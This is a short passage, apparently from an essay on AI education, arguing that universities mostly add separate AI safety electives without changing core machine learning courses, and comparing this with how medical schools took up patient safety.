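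So far, though, universities have mostly used this freedom to add courses. Neither Harvard's safety course nor Toronto's applied course changed the core machine learning course, and a department that already offers a safety elective may feel less need to change anything else. New material can also be dropped quickly. A professor who adds a class on the Hugging Face incident in 2027 can replace it with a newer topic in 2028. Medical schools were slow to add patient safety, but a subject is harder to remove once a curriculum committee has approved it.
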